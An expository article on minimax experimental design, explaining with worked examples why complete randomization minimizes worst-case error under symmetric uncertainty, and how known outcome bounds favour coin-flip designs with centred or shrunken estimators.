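# Minimax Experimental Design: Assigning Treatments When the Model May Be Wrong

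## The experimenter's choice and the worst case

Minimax experimental design is a method from statistics and decision theory for deciding which units in an experiment receive a treatment when the experimenter does not know how the outcomes will behave. The experimenter lists the possible states of the world, finds each assignment rule's largest error across them, and adopts the rule whose largest error is smallest. The chosen rule depends heavily on which states are listed. For some sets of states it is plain randomization, and for others it is a random choice among a few well-matched groups. Statisticians still disagree about whether minimax reasoning supports random choice at all.

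The units in an experiment differ before anyone treats them. Zhao (2024), in *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens*, gives examples that range from 18 Holstein cows in Iowa, on which an agricultural station compared feeding plans in the winter of 1939–40, to a Tennessee trial of small school classes with about 6,500 pupils. Some cows give more milk than others whatever they eat. If the better milkers happen to land in one group, the comparison of feeding plans is misleading, and with only 18 cows such chance differences are less likely to even out. Large technology firms have the same problem in some of their tests. When Uber switches a whole city between two pricing rules about every 160 minutes, each unit is a stretch of time, and a test of a few weeks yields only a few hundred units.

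### Potential outcomes and the error of an estimate

Each unit i has two potential outcomes, yᵢ(1) if it is treated and yᵢ(0) if it is not. The experimenter observes only one of them, since a cow that ate grain on Monday cannot also have gone without it that day. The average treatment effect is the mean of yᵢ(1) − yᵢ(0) over the units, so half the numbers that define it are always missing. This notation is valid only if treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of the others.

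Jerzy Neyman devised this description in a 1923 Polish paper on crop trials. The English translation, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990), presents it as a row of urns, one for each crop variety. Each urn holds one ball per plot, labeled with the yield that variety would give on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others.

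A design is a probability distribution over the possible ways of assigning units to treatment and control. Under complete randomization, the number of treated units is fixed, and every assignment with that number is equally likely. Under independent (Bernoulli) randomization, a separate coin flip decides each unit's treatment, so the number treated varies. Under a single partition, the experimenter splits the units into two fixed groups, and chance decides only which group gets the treatment. A nonrandom assignment is also a design, with probability one on a single assignment.

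Once the outcomes are in, the usual estimator is the difference in means, which subtracts the control group's mean outcome from the treated group's. Its bias is the gap between its average value and the true effect. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and the estimate's own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect, and the three obey an identity:

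mean squared error = bias² + variance

The averages here run over the lottery that assigns treatment, with the potential outcomes held as fixed, unknown numbers. Random noise in the outcomes, where there is any, adds a second source of variation. Under complete randomization the difference in means has no bias, so its mean squared error is all variance. When half of n units receive treatment, Neyman's formula for that variance reduces to

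(σ₁² + σ₀² + 2rσ₁σ₀) / (n − 1)

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances across units of the treated and untreated potential outcomes, and r is the correlation between the two. No experiment can reveal r, because nobody ever sees both outcomes of the same unit. Neyman advised setting r = 1, which makes the variance as large as it can be, and accepted that the resulting standard error would often be too big. That is already worst-case reasoning, though about a single unknown number and only after the experimenter has chosen the design.

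The case for assigning treatments by lot came from R. A. Fisher, at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In a later note on Fisher (1926), *The arrangement of field experiments*, he recalled that experimenters had been confusing two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of the error. Fisher wanted similar plots grouped together for precision, and a random arrangement within those limits so that the estimate of error would be valid. Mean squared error measures only precision. A minimax argument for randomization therefore has to show that randomizing itself keeps the mean squared error down when outcomes are unfavourable, which Fisher's argument about valid error estimates did not need to show.

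### Four units and six assignments

In this example, four units have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a covariate, a characteristic measured before assignment. *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (Kasy, 2016) uses the same four numbers. Each unit is named after its value, so "unit 3" is the unit whose covariate is 3. Two units get the treatment, and there are six ways to choose them. These six assignments come from three partitions of the units into pairs, because either pair in a partition can be the treated one.

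| Partition | Treated units | Control units | Treated mean minus control mean of the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 0 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −1 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | +1 |
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | −2 |
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | +2 |

Covariate balance means that the treatment groups have similar covariate values. If a covariate takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, only splitting the units into {0, 3} and {1, 2} balances it exactly, with a mean of 1.5 in each group.

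How much that helps depends on how outcomes vary with the covariate. Suppose that each unit's untreated outcome equals its covariate plus random noise with variance 1, and that treatment adds 1. Any difference between the groups' average covariates then adds an equal error to the estimate. With two units in each group, the mean squared error is 1 from the noise plus the square of that difference, so Kasy's figures are 1 for the balanced partition, 2 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}, and 5 for {0, 1} against {2, 3}. Complete randomization averages over all six such assignments and has a mean squared error of 2.7. Independent coin flips, repeated whenever all four units land in the same group, have a higher error of 3.2 because they also allow groups of one and three.

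Neyman's formula also gives 2.7. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have variance 1.25, and r is 1 because treatment adds the same amount to everyone, so the lottery contributes (1.25 + 1.25 + 2.5)/3, or about 1.7, and the noise adds 1. Kasy counts the covariate gap of a particular assignment as bias because he looks at the experiment after the draw. Before the draw, gaps of +2 and −2 are equally likely and cancel on average, so the same error counts as variance. Both ways of counting give the same mean squared error.

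Kasy then tries a second model, in which outcomes fall with the square of the covariate. The mean squared errors rise to 5, 10 and 37, but the ranking of the partitions stays the same. The balanced partition does worst, however, if units 0 and 3 have an outcome of 1 and units 1 and 2 an outcome of 0, with no noise and no treatment effect. This could happen if the outcome were hospital visits, the covariate were age, and the youngest and oldest patients fell ill most. The balanced partition puts both high-outcome units in the same group, so the estimate is always off by 1. The other two partitions split those units and make no error. Complete randomization picks the balanced partition a third of the time, so its mean squared error is 1/3.

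William Gosset, who published as "Student", thought it pedantic to go ahead with a field layout that one knows beforehand will probably mislead. But as Kallus points out in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020), knowing this requires a belief about how outcomes depend on the covariate. In the earlier *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments* (2017), Kallus builds a larger example in which complete randomization beats several standard methods of balancing. Kallus admits that the example looks contrived, but replies that calling it contrived requires some idea of what a natural pattern would be, and that an experimenter with such an idea should state it and build it into the design.

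### A game against Nature

The minimax approach turns this into a game. The experimenter announces a design. An adversary, by custom called Nature, knows the design but not how the lottery will fall, and picks the potential outcomes from an agreed collection of possibilities, the uncertainty set. The lottery then assigns the treatments, and the experimenter pays the adversary the squared error of the estimate. What one side loses the other gains, so the game is zero-sum. On average the payment is the mean squared error, and the smallest worst-case expected loss that the experimenter can guarantee is the minimax risk:

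minimax risk = min over designs of (max over outcome patterns in the set of the expected loss)

The example with four units is small enough to solve by hand. Let the uncertainty set contain every pattern in which two units have an outcome of 1, two have an outcome of 0, and treatment has no effect. If the experimenter always uses one partition, balanced or not, the adversary puts the two 1s in the same group and gets a payoff of 1. If the experimenter chooses between two partitions with equal probability, the adversary does this for one of them and gets an expected payoff of 1/2. Complete randomization gives each of the three partitions a probability of 1/3, so the adversary's expected payoff is 1/3 whatever pattern it picks. No other choice of probabilities can improve on this, because at least one partition must have a probability of 1/3 or more, and the adversary will target that one.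 A related argument covers any number of units, provided the uncertainty set is symmetric across them.

Whether randomization protects against the worst case depends on whether the worst case is chosen before or after the treatment assignment is drawn. In Kasy's account, it is chosen after the draw, separately for each assignment, so randomization offers no protection.

Abraham Wald brought this way of thinking into statistics. He studied minimax solutions in a 1939 paper, connected them with John von Neumann's theory of games in 1945, and gave the full theory in Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, where choosing what to observe is part of the decision. He recognized that the analogy with games is weak because an experimenter wants a small error, but nobody can seriously hold that Nature wants a large one. He argued only that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is perhaps not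 unreasonable to behave as though Nature were hostile. It may be better to describe the adversary as a device for getting guarantees. If complete randomization keeps the mean squared error at 1/3 against an opponent who is trying to raise it, it also does so when soil, weather or human biology determines the pattern. The experimenter can rely on this without assigning probabilities to the different patterns.

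However, the guarantee covers only the uncertainty set, which contains every assumption about the world. Suppose the experimenter is certain that outcomes rise or fall in a straight line with the covariate, and that treatment adds the same amount to every unit. The adversary can then choose only the line, and the balanced partition cancels any line exactly, so the worst-case error from assignment is zero. If the set also includes the hospital pattern, the balanced partition no longer guarantees zero error. The set must also limit the size of the outcomes. Multiplying every outcome by 10 multiplies the mean squared error by 100, so without a limit the adversary could make any design's error arbitrarily large. The form of this limit also matters. *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, a 2026 paper, finds that complete randomization may stop being minimax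 when the experimenter knows an upper and a lower limit for each outcome, as with any yes-or-no result.

 

The experimenter can also choose the estimator, which so far has been fixed as the difference in means. *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded* pairs independent randomization with a regression on outcomes measured from the midpoint of their range. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) optimizes over all designs and estimators together, and arrives at a form of independent randomization with a nonlinear shrinkage estimator.

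### Risk, regret and the prior

It can be sensible to rank designs by regret instead of by their largest loss. Suppose an experimenter has two designs and there are two possible states of the world. Design A loses 1 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. Design B loses 5 in both. A design's regret in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss available in that state.

| | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest loss | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
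|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Design B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An experimenter who minimizes the largest loss chooses B, since its largest loss is 5 and A's is 6. One who minimizes the largest regret chooses A, because A's loss is only 1 more than B's in state 2, while B's is 4 more than A's in state 1. Many people will find A the more natural choice here because B does only slightly better in the bad state and much worse in the good one.

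A Bayesian experimenter starts from a prior, a probability for each state, and minimizes the average loss under it, the Bayes risk. If state 1 has probability p, the Bayes risk is 6 − 5p for design A and 5 for design B, so A is better whenever p exceeds 1/5. The minimax criterion can also be described in terms of priors, because a rule's maximum risk equals its worst Bayes risk over all possible priors, as Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) note in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*. A Bayesian who gave state 2 a probability of at least 80 percent would also choose B. As a compromise between the two criteria, the experimenter can take the worst case over a limited range of priors. Someone confident that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 faces a worst Bayes risk of 4.5 with A, and so prefers it to B.

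Leonard Savage gave the regret criterion its standard form in the early 1950s. Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, calls the shortfall "loss" instead of "regret", which he thought was too emotional and likely to suggest that the person eventually learns how large the shortfall was. He at first credited the idea to Wald, who told him it was Savage's own.

Savage argues against minimizing the largest plain loss with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit of utility. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 through injury if it is not. The only way to be sure of losing no more than 1 is to throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, so someone who minimizes the largest loss ignores all evidence. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. If a test errs one time in ten, whichever state the ladder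 is in, obeying it has an expected regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Someone who minimizes the largest regret would therefore rather obey the test than discard the ladder untested. Savage's objection is serious for a theory of experiments because a rule that can make all data worthless is a poor guide to collecting them.

Minimizing the largest regret has its own drawback: adding a design that isn't chosen can change the choice between the others. If the table gains a design C that loses 8 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the largest regrets become 6 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so an experimenter who must pick a single design switches from A to B. Randomizing between designs can also reduce the largest regret. In the original table, choosing A with probability 4/5 and B otherwise lowers it to 0.8, whereas no such mixture improves on B for someone who minimizes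 the largest loss. Savage conceded that minimax regret can give silly advice. A follower of the rule who was offered an even-money bet that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970 would flip a coin to choose a side, though the sensible side was obvious. He thought the rule most acceptable when the loss it guarantees is small compared with what the serious alternatives might lose.

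In much of experimental design, the choice between risk and regret does not arise. In plain estimation, someone who knew the true treatment effect could report it without error, so the lowest attainable loss is zero and, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, maximum risk equals maximum regret. The two differ when some loss remains even for someone who knows the state. In the table, for example, the loss in state 2 is at least 5 under either design. The same happens when the loss measures the welfare of the people affected by the decision, because even the better of two treatments may leave some of them ill.

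## Why complete randomization wins when nothing distinguishes the units

In the four-unit game, complete randomization was the experimenter's best choice because the adversary could always target the partition that came up most often. The same holds for any even number of units n if exactly half get the treatment, the estimator is the difference in means, and the uncertainty set is symmetric. A set is symmetric if, for every pattern of outcomes it contains, it also contains every reordering of those outcomes among the units. An experimenter with a symmetric set may have firm views about how much patients differ, or how many will recover, but none about which patients will do well.

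### Averaging over relabellings

Write w for an assignment, η(w) for the probability that the design η gives it, y for the pattern of potential outcomes, and L(w, y) for the squared error of the estimate when the lottery draws w. The risk of the design, here its mean squared error, is an average over assignments:

risk(η, y) = Σ η(w) L(w, y), summed over all assignments w

If an experimenter draws one of several designs at random and uses it, the risk of the whole procedure is the average of the designs' risks.

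Relabelling the units in both the assignments and the outcomes keeps the same outcomes in the same groups, so the error does not change. Relabelling only the design therefore has the same effect on risk as applying the reverse relabelling to only the outcomes. For example, suppose a design always splits four units into {0, 3} and {1, 2}, and the outcomes of units 0 to 3 are (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping units 1 and 3 in the design gives the split {0, 1} and {2, 3}, which makes no error on these outcomes. Swapping the outcomes of units 1 and 3 instead gives (1, 1, 0, 0), on which the original split also makes no error.

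In a symmetric set, reshuffling the outcomes in any pattern gives another pattern in the set. Relabelling a design therefore changes only which pattern each risk belongs to, so the worst case stays the same. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the n! relabellings at random before running the design. Against any given pattern, the risk of this procedure is the average of the original design's risks over the n! reshufflings of that pattern, all of which are in the set. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the procedure's worst case is no higher than the original design's.

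Random relabelling turns any design that treats exactly n/2 units into complete randomization, because exactly (n/2)! × (n/2)! shuffles turn one given assignment into another. With four units, that is 4 of the 24 shuffles for each of the six assignments, so each assignment has probability 1/6. No design therefore has a smaller worst case than complete randomization.

The same reasoning shows that complete randomization's risk against a pattern equals any other design's average risk over all reorderings of that pattern. Nordin and Schultzberg (2020) use this fact to prove the minimax result again in *Properties of restricted randomization with implications for experimental design*. In their example, four units have untreated outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and treated outcomes of 4, 6, 1 and 7. The three partitions have mean squared errors of 0.25, 1 and 6.25, and complete randomization has their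 average, 2.5. Choosing at random between two of the partitions gives an error from 0.625 to 3.625, depending on the pair, and the average over the pairs is also 2.5. An experimenter who cannot tell the partitions apart therefore expects the same error from all these designs, but the actual error varies more for designs that allow fewer assignments.

### The factor n − 1

With outcomes (1, 0, 0, 1), the mean squared error is 1 under the balanced partition and 1/3 under complete randomization. The first is three times the second, and with four units, 3 is n − 1. Kallus's paper on the optimality of randomization derives the factor n − 1 for any even n from a matrix of how often the design puts each pair of units in the same group.

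Let uᵢ be +1 if unit i gets the treatment and −1 if it does not, and let mᵢ be the midpoint of its two potential outcomes. With equal groups, a little algebra gives

estimate − true effect = (2/n) Σ uᵢmᵢ

Treatment effects may differ from unit to unit, but they enter the error only through the midpoints. Squaring this and averaging over the lottery gives

mean squared error = (4/n²) Σ Qᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ, summed over all i and j, where Qᵢⱼ is the average of uᵢuⱼ

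The entry Qᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j always land in the same group and −1 if they never do.

Suppose the uncertainty set limits only the total variation of the midpoints, S = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)², where m̄ is their mean. Reordering the outcomes doesn't change S, so the set is symmetric. The largest mean squared error is 4λS/n², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Q. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change, and the adversary maximizes the error by aligning the outcomes with the direction that Q stretches most.

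The eigenvalues of Q sum to n, because every diagonal entry is 1. One of them is zero, because raising all the outcomes by the same amount does not change the difference in means. The other n − 1 therefore sum to n, and the largest cannot be below n/(n − 1). Complete randomization reaches this minimum because it gives every pair of units the same entry, −1/(n − 1), which makes the n − 1 eigenvalues equal. A single partition puts all of n into one eigenvalue, so its worst case is n − 1 times as large. With four units, the three remaining eigenvalues are four times the probabilities of the three partitions, which is why the adversary's payoff in the four-unit game was always the largest of those probabilities.

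The calculation also covers designs between these extremes. A block design sorts the units into blocks, usually by a covariate, and treats a random half of each block. Matched pairs are blocks of two. In the table, S equals n. This is the case, for example, when half the units have an outcome of 1 and half have −1, whatever their treatment.

| Design | Largest eigenvalue | Worst-case mean squared error | With 64 units |
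|---|---|---|---|
| Complete randomization | n/(n − 1) | 4/(n − 1) | 0.063 |
| Eight equal blocks | n/(n − 8) | 4/(n − 8) | 0.071 |
| Matched pairs | 2 | 8/n | 0.125 |
| Single partition | n | 4 | 4 |

All four of these errors occur in the contrived example from the 2017 paper by Kallus. The single partition comes from rerandomization, in which the experimenter redraws the assignment until the groups' covariate means are close enough. In this example, the standard is so strict that only one partition passes. Blocks and pairs risk fairly little by comparison. Even uninformative pairs at most double the worst case, and an experimenter with a decent covariate may well accept that.

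The single partition's worst case does not shrink as n grows. More units normally help because chance differences between them even out, but here the experimenter fixes the two groups beforehand, and the coin flip determines only the sign of the error. The size of the error is the gap between the groups' average outcomes. If every unit in one group has an outcome of 1 and every unit in the other has −1, the estimate is off by 2 whether there are 64 units or 64,000. Real outcomes will seldom line up so badly with a partition, but a symmetric set does not exclude this case. Complete randomization makes the gap shrink as n grows because it draws the partition itself at random.

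A design can be restrictive without running this risk. Eight units can be split equally between treatment and control in 70 ways. An experimenter can choose seven partitions of the units into two groups of four so that any two units are in the same group in exactly three of the seven. Since either group can be the treated one, this gives 14 assignments. The matrix Q is then the same as under complete randomization, and so is the mean squared error for every pattern. Nordin and Schultzberg measure how closely a design's assignments resemble one another, and show that the spread of the possible mean squared errors increases linearly with this measure. In their simulations, algorithms that search for well-balanced assignments usually keep the measure low. They fail mainly when outliers in the covariates force some units always to be treated together.

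### Blocks, ideal models and the choice of estimator

Nordin and Schultzberg credit the minimax property to a 1971 paper by Bradley Efron and to Wu's 1981 paper, *On the Robustness and Efficiency of Some Randomized Designs*. In Zhao's two-treatment version of Wu's argument, a unit's outcome is the effect of its treatment plus an unknown constant for that unit plus random noise. The adversary chooses the unit constants, which are model violations because a simple analysis leaves them out. Wu judges a design's model-robustness by how it performs under such violations, and shows that balanced complete randomization, the randomized complete block design and the randomized Latin square are each model-robust in their own setting.

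These settings differ in which relabellings leave the uncertainty set unchanged. If the northern plots of a field may differ systematically from the southern ones, an experimenter can swap the names of two northern plots without changing the set, but not those of a northern and a southern plot. Averaging only over the permitted relabellings then leads to randomization within blocks. In a Latin square, a grid of plots where each treatment appears once in every row and column, the permitted relabellings move whole rows and whole columns.

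Wu also compares the designs' efficiency and finds that the ranking depends on the pattern of the model violations. With the 64 units in the table, for example, if all the variation lies between the eight blocks, the block design has no error, while complete randomization still has an error of 0.063. If all the variation lies within the blocks, the block design is slightly worse, at 0.071. Wu's comparisons match the intuitive reasons statisticians already had for recommending each design. They also show why the minimax theorem is not an argument against blocking, since an experimenter who blocks has a different uncertainty set in mind.

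When an experiment compares several treatments or doses, statisticians usually plan it with an ideal model that ignores differences between units. A design is A-optimal if it minimizes the average variance of the estimated coefficients under this model. *Minimaxity for Randomized Designs* (Li, 1983) shows that, even when units differ, randomizing an A-optimal design in the standard way and analysing it by least squares is minimax in most cases, under squared loss and with linear estimators. *Minimaxity of Randomized Optimal Designs* (Hooper, 1989) extends this to L-optimal designs, which minimize the variance of whichever combinations of the coefficients the experimenter cares about.

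So the ideal model determines the treatments and the group sizes, and the random draw only decides which unit gets which treatment. With two treatments and noise of variance σ², the variance of the estimate under the ideal model is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers treated and untreated. For the 18 Iowa cows, that is 0.22σ² with two groups of nine and 0.25σ² with groups of twelve and six. Waite and Woods (2020), in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies*, prove that randomizing an optimal design and using least squares remains minimax, under suitable conditions, when the treatment affects some units more than others. Their result still assumes that the outcomes do not respond to the draw.

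In these papers, the violations are in the unit effects and covariates get little attention. In Kallus's 2017 paper, the experimenter sees covariates and may balance them by any method, on three conditions: the assignment uses only pre-treatment information, the groups are equal in size, and swapping the labels "treatment" and "control" leaves every assignment's probability unchanged. The adversary may choose any outcomes for which complete randomization would have a variance of V. Every permitted design then has a variance of at least V for some choice of outcomes, and a design that uses only one partition of the units can reach V(n − 1). Kallus calls this a "no free lunch" theorem, after a result of that name by David Wolpert and William Macready. Measuring a covariate doesn't break the symmetry between units without an assumption about how outcomes depend on it. Nordin and Schultzberg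 make the same point about a trial that puts equal numbers of men and women in each group: recording sex does not help if it has no bearing on the outcome.

In *Why randomize?*, Bai (2023) lets the experimenter choose the estimator too. The worst case is taken over a symmetric class of distributions for the data, and treatment effects may differ between units. Whatever assignment vector and estimator the experimenter starts with, randomly permuting the vector across all units is minimax. Under further conditions, complete randomization and the difference in means are the best joint choice of design and linear estimator. If the symmetry holds only within blocks, the estimator becomes a weighted average of the differences in means within blocks. The group sizes follow the Neyman allocation, so they are proportional to the standard deviations of the treated and untreated outcomes. If treated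 outcomes have twice the standard deviation of untreated ones, two thirds of the units get the treatment.

### Taking the premises away

The result depends most on symmetry. If the set contains a pattern but not its reorderings, relabelling a design may expose it to an error that the original avoided, and averaging can then raise the worst case. For example, if the four units' outcomes are sure to lie on a line with a slope of 1, averaging the balanced partition over all relabellings raises the error from assignment from zero to about 1.7. If the experimenter knows that the set contains only multiples of a single pattern, such as a line, using one partition is optimal. Kallus shows that other asymmetric sets still require a lottery over several partitions, and which lottery depends on how the set links outcomes to covariates.

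The symmetry proof also works for losses other than squared error. It requires only that the loss be determined by which outcomes land in which group, and that a mixture of designs never do worse than the worst design in it. Bai (2020), in *Essays on the Econometrics of Randomized Controlled Trials*, states the second condition as quasi-convexity and notes that it also holds for quantiles of the loss and for the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold. The argument fails if the loss depends on who gets the treatment, as when a doctor wants the sickest patients treated.

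The n − 1 factor, however, does come from squaring the error. With 100 units, half with an outcome of 1 and half with 0, the unlucky partition's squared error is 99 times that of complete randomization, but its absolute error is only about 12 times as large. The eight-unit design with 14 assignments also stops matching complete randomization under other losses. If the outcomes are 1 in one half of one of its partitions and 0 in the other half, both designs have a mean squared error of 1/7, but the 14-assignment design is off by a full 1 with probability 1/7, compared with 1/35 for complete randomization.

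The same argument works for any other estimator that ignores the units' names. The relabelling step fails for a regression that adjusts for covariates, because moving the outcomes between units while the covariates stay fixed changes the estimate. The main advantage of the difference in means is that it stays the same when every outcome rises by the same amount. An estimator that divides each group's total by the group's expected size, instead of its actual size, lacks this property. If separate coin flips assign the treatment, and all n units have the outcome c whether or not they are treated, this estimator has a mean squared error of 4c²/n, which is 100 for four units with an outcome of 10. The difference in means has no error in this case, as long as both groups contain at least one unit. An adversary who can set c as high as it likes can therefore make the other estimator's error as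 large as it likes. However, when the outcomes have known limits and the experimenter may use any estimator, *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* finds that complete randomization with the difference in means is minimax only to first order.

Without a fixed group size, complete randomization is no longer the only symmetric design. Independent coin flips with the same probability for every unit are also unchanged by relabelling the units. According to *Minimax designs and estimators for causal inference under network interference* (2026), designs with this property differ only in how they draw the number of treated units. Once that number is drawn, every assignment with that many treated units is equally likely, so the proof leaves the experimenter to choose the probability of each group size.

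Choosing among those lotteries takes a second argument. In the model with unit constants, let s² be the variance of the constants, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. Treating n₁ units at random gives a mean squared error of (s² + σ²)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which is smallest for equal groups whatever s² the adversary chooses. Coin flips sometimes produce unequal groups, which increases the error. With two 1s and two 0s among four units, a split of one against three has a mean squared error of 4/9. Flips that the experimenter repeats whenever all four units land together average 0.40, against 0.33 for complete randomization. This argument assumes the difference in means and equal variances in the two groups. It can also fail when outcomes have known limits. *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded* explains that the adversary then cannot raise the level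 of the outcomes indefinitely, and a random group size becomes useful to an estimator built for it.

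## How known limits on outcomes change the best design

A yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 1, and an exam score has a lowest and a highest mark. The uncertainty set then contains every pattern in which all potential outcomes lie between a known lower limit L and a known upper limit U. This set is symmetric, so complete randomization is still the best design for an experimenter who must treat exactly half of the units and use the difference in means. In 2026, Peter Hull, in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, and Timothy Sudijono, Edgar Dobriban and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, independently concluded that a separate fair coin flip for each unit is minimax if the experimenter may also choose the estimator and let the group sizes vary.

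### The cost of fixing the group size

If an experimenter treats two of four units, chosen at random, learning that unit 0 is treated lowers unit 1's chance of treatment from 1/2 to 1/3, because only one place is left for three units. Complete randomization always makes assignments negatively correlated in this way, and every off-diagonal entry of the matrix Q from the previous section is −1/(n − 1). Every design with equal groups has some negative entries in Q. The uᵢ, which are +1 for treated units and −1 for untreated units, always sum to zero in such a design, so the entries of Q also sum to zero. Since the n diagonal entries are each 1, the off-diagonal entries must sum to −n.

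An adversary can exploit the negative correlation between assignments by giving half of the units the outcome U and the other half L, whatever their treatment. Two units at opposite limits push the estimate in the same direction when they are in different groups, and the negative correlation makes that more likely than not. With four units and outcomes between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the difference in means would be 1/4 if the assignments were uncorrelated and the estimator ignored the group sizes. The correlation adds 1/12, which gives the 1/3 from the four-unit game. For any even n, the worst-case mean squared error is (U − L)²/(n − 1).

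Coin flips remove the correlation, but with the difference in means, the uneven groups raise the worst-case error by more than removing the correlation lowers it. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Sudijono and colleagues calculate that the difference in means has a worst-case error of about 1/n + 2/n² with coin flips and about 1/n + 1/n² with complete randomization. Coin flips help only if the experimenter uses an estimator that does not lose precision when the groups are uneven.

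### Centring outcomes at the midpoint

Dividing each group's total by the group's expected size, n/2, fails when outcomes have no limits, because the adversary can raise their overall level. With limits, the experimenter can first subtract the midpoint of the range, M = (L + U)/2, from every observed outcome Yᵢ:

centred estimate = (2/n) × [sum of (Yᵢ − M) over treated units − sum of (Yᵢ − M) over untreated units]

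To find its error, write the observed outcome as Yᵢ = mᵢ + uᵢτᵢ/2, where mᵢ is the midpoint of the unit's own two potential outcomes and τᵢ is its treatment effect. Multiplying by uᵢ, whose square is always 1, and adding up over the units gives

centred estimate − true effect = (2/n) Σ uᵢ(mᵢ − M)

Under independent coin flips the cross-products average to zero, so

mean squared error = (4/n²) Σ (mᵢ − M)² ≤ (U − L)²/n

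because no mᵢ can be further than (U − L)/2 from M. For four units with outcomes between 0 and 1, the worst case is 1/4.

The difference between 1/3 and 1/4 is easiest to see by listing all 16 ways four units can have outcomes of 0 or 1 when treatment has no effect.

| Units with outcome 1 | Number of patterns | Complete randomization, difference in means | Coin flips, centred estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
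| None or all four | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One or three | 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two | 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Average over the 16 patterns | | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both procedures have the same average error. Complete randomization has no error when all four units are alike, but an above-average error when they are evenly divided. Since the adversary can choose an even division, the experimenter does better with a procedure that has the same error for every pattern.

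Hull proves that no design can lower this average if the estimator is linear in the outcomes and meets one condition. An estimator is linear if, once the lottery has assigned the treatments, the estimate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outcomes. The condition is that the estimate rises by t when every unit's treatment effect rises by t and the midpoints mᵢ stay the same. The difference in means meets this condition, as do the usual regressions with covariates. Under the condition, the squared weights add up to at least 4/n, so when the adversary picks L or U for each unit by a separate coin flip, the squared error averages at least (U − L)²/n under any design. The worst case cannot be below this average, and it equals (U − L)²/n when coin flips assign the treatments and the estimator is the centred one.

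The eigenvalue argument from the previous section gives the same result. Equal groups force one eigenvalue of Q to be zero. Once M constrains the level of the outcomes, the total of n can be spread across all n eigenvalues, and coin flips make each of them 1.

This is a weak reason to abandon complete randomization. Its worst case is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is only 1 percent for 100 units, though fixing the size within every matched pair doubles the worst case. The centred estimator can also give answers that are hard to defend. Suppose all four patients in a trial recover, and coin flips assigned three of them to treatment. The difference in means is zero, but the centred estimate is (2/4) × (3/2 − 1/2), a 50 percentage point increase in the recovery rate. The experimenter makes only one draw, so can't rely on such errors cancelling over repeated draws.

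Survey statisticians face a closely related problem when they observe some units' values and estimate the total for all of them. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, let each unit have its own known interval, with half-width rᵢ, and consider every unbiased estimator. If unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, the worst-case squared error is at least

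Σ rᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

A sampling design can reach this bound only if any two units are included independently of each other, so samples of fixed size generally miss it. The estimator that reaches it starts with the sum of all the interval midpoints and adds each sampled unit's deviation from its midpoint, divided by πᵢ. If the experimenter can also choose the probabilities, the best ones are proportional to the interval widths, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with four units whose intervals have widths 3, 3, 1 and 1, and a budget for two observations on average, sampling every unit with probability 1/2 gives a worst case of 5. Probabilities of 3/4 for the wide intervals and 1/4 for the narrow ones reduce it to 3.

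Aronow and Lopatto's condition concerns only pairs of units. The centred estimator's mean squared error also depends only on how pairs are assigned, since Q describes only pairs. For example, an experimenter with four units could choose with equal probability among the eight assignments that treat none, two or all four of them. Any two units' treatments are then independent, so the centred estimator has the same mean squared error as under coin flips.

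### Shrinking the estimate

The condition on the estimator rules out a much larger improvement. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the true effect lies between −1 and 1. An experimenter can then multiply the centred estimate by a factor λ below 1, which reduces its noise but biases it when the effect is large.

Two cases determine the best factor. If treatment has no effect and every outcome is at a limit, the centred estimate has a mean squared error of 1/n, which shrinkage reduces to λ²/n. If treatment raises every unit's outcome from 0 to 1, the centred estimate is exactly 1 for every draw of the lottery, so the shrunken one is always off by 1 − λ. Raising λ increases the first error and decreases the second. They are equal when

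λ = √n/(√n + 1), with a worst-case mean squared error of 1/(√n + 1)²

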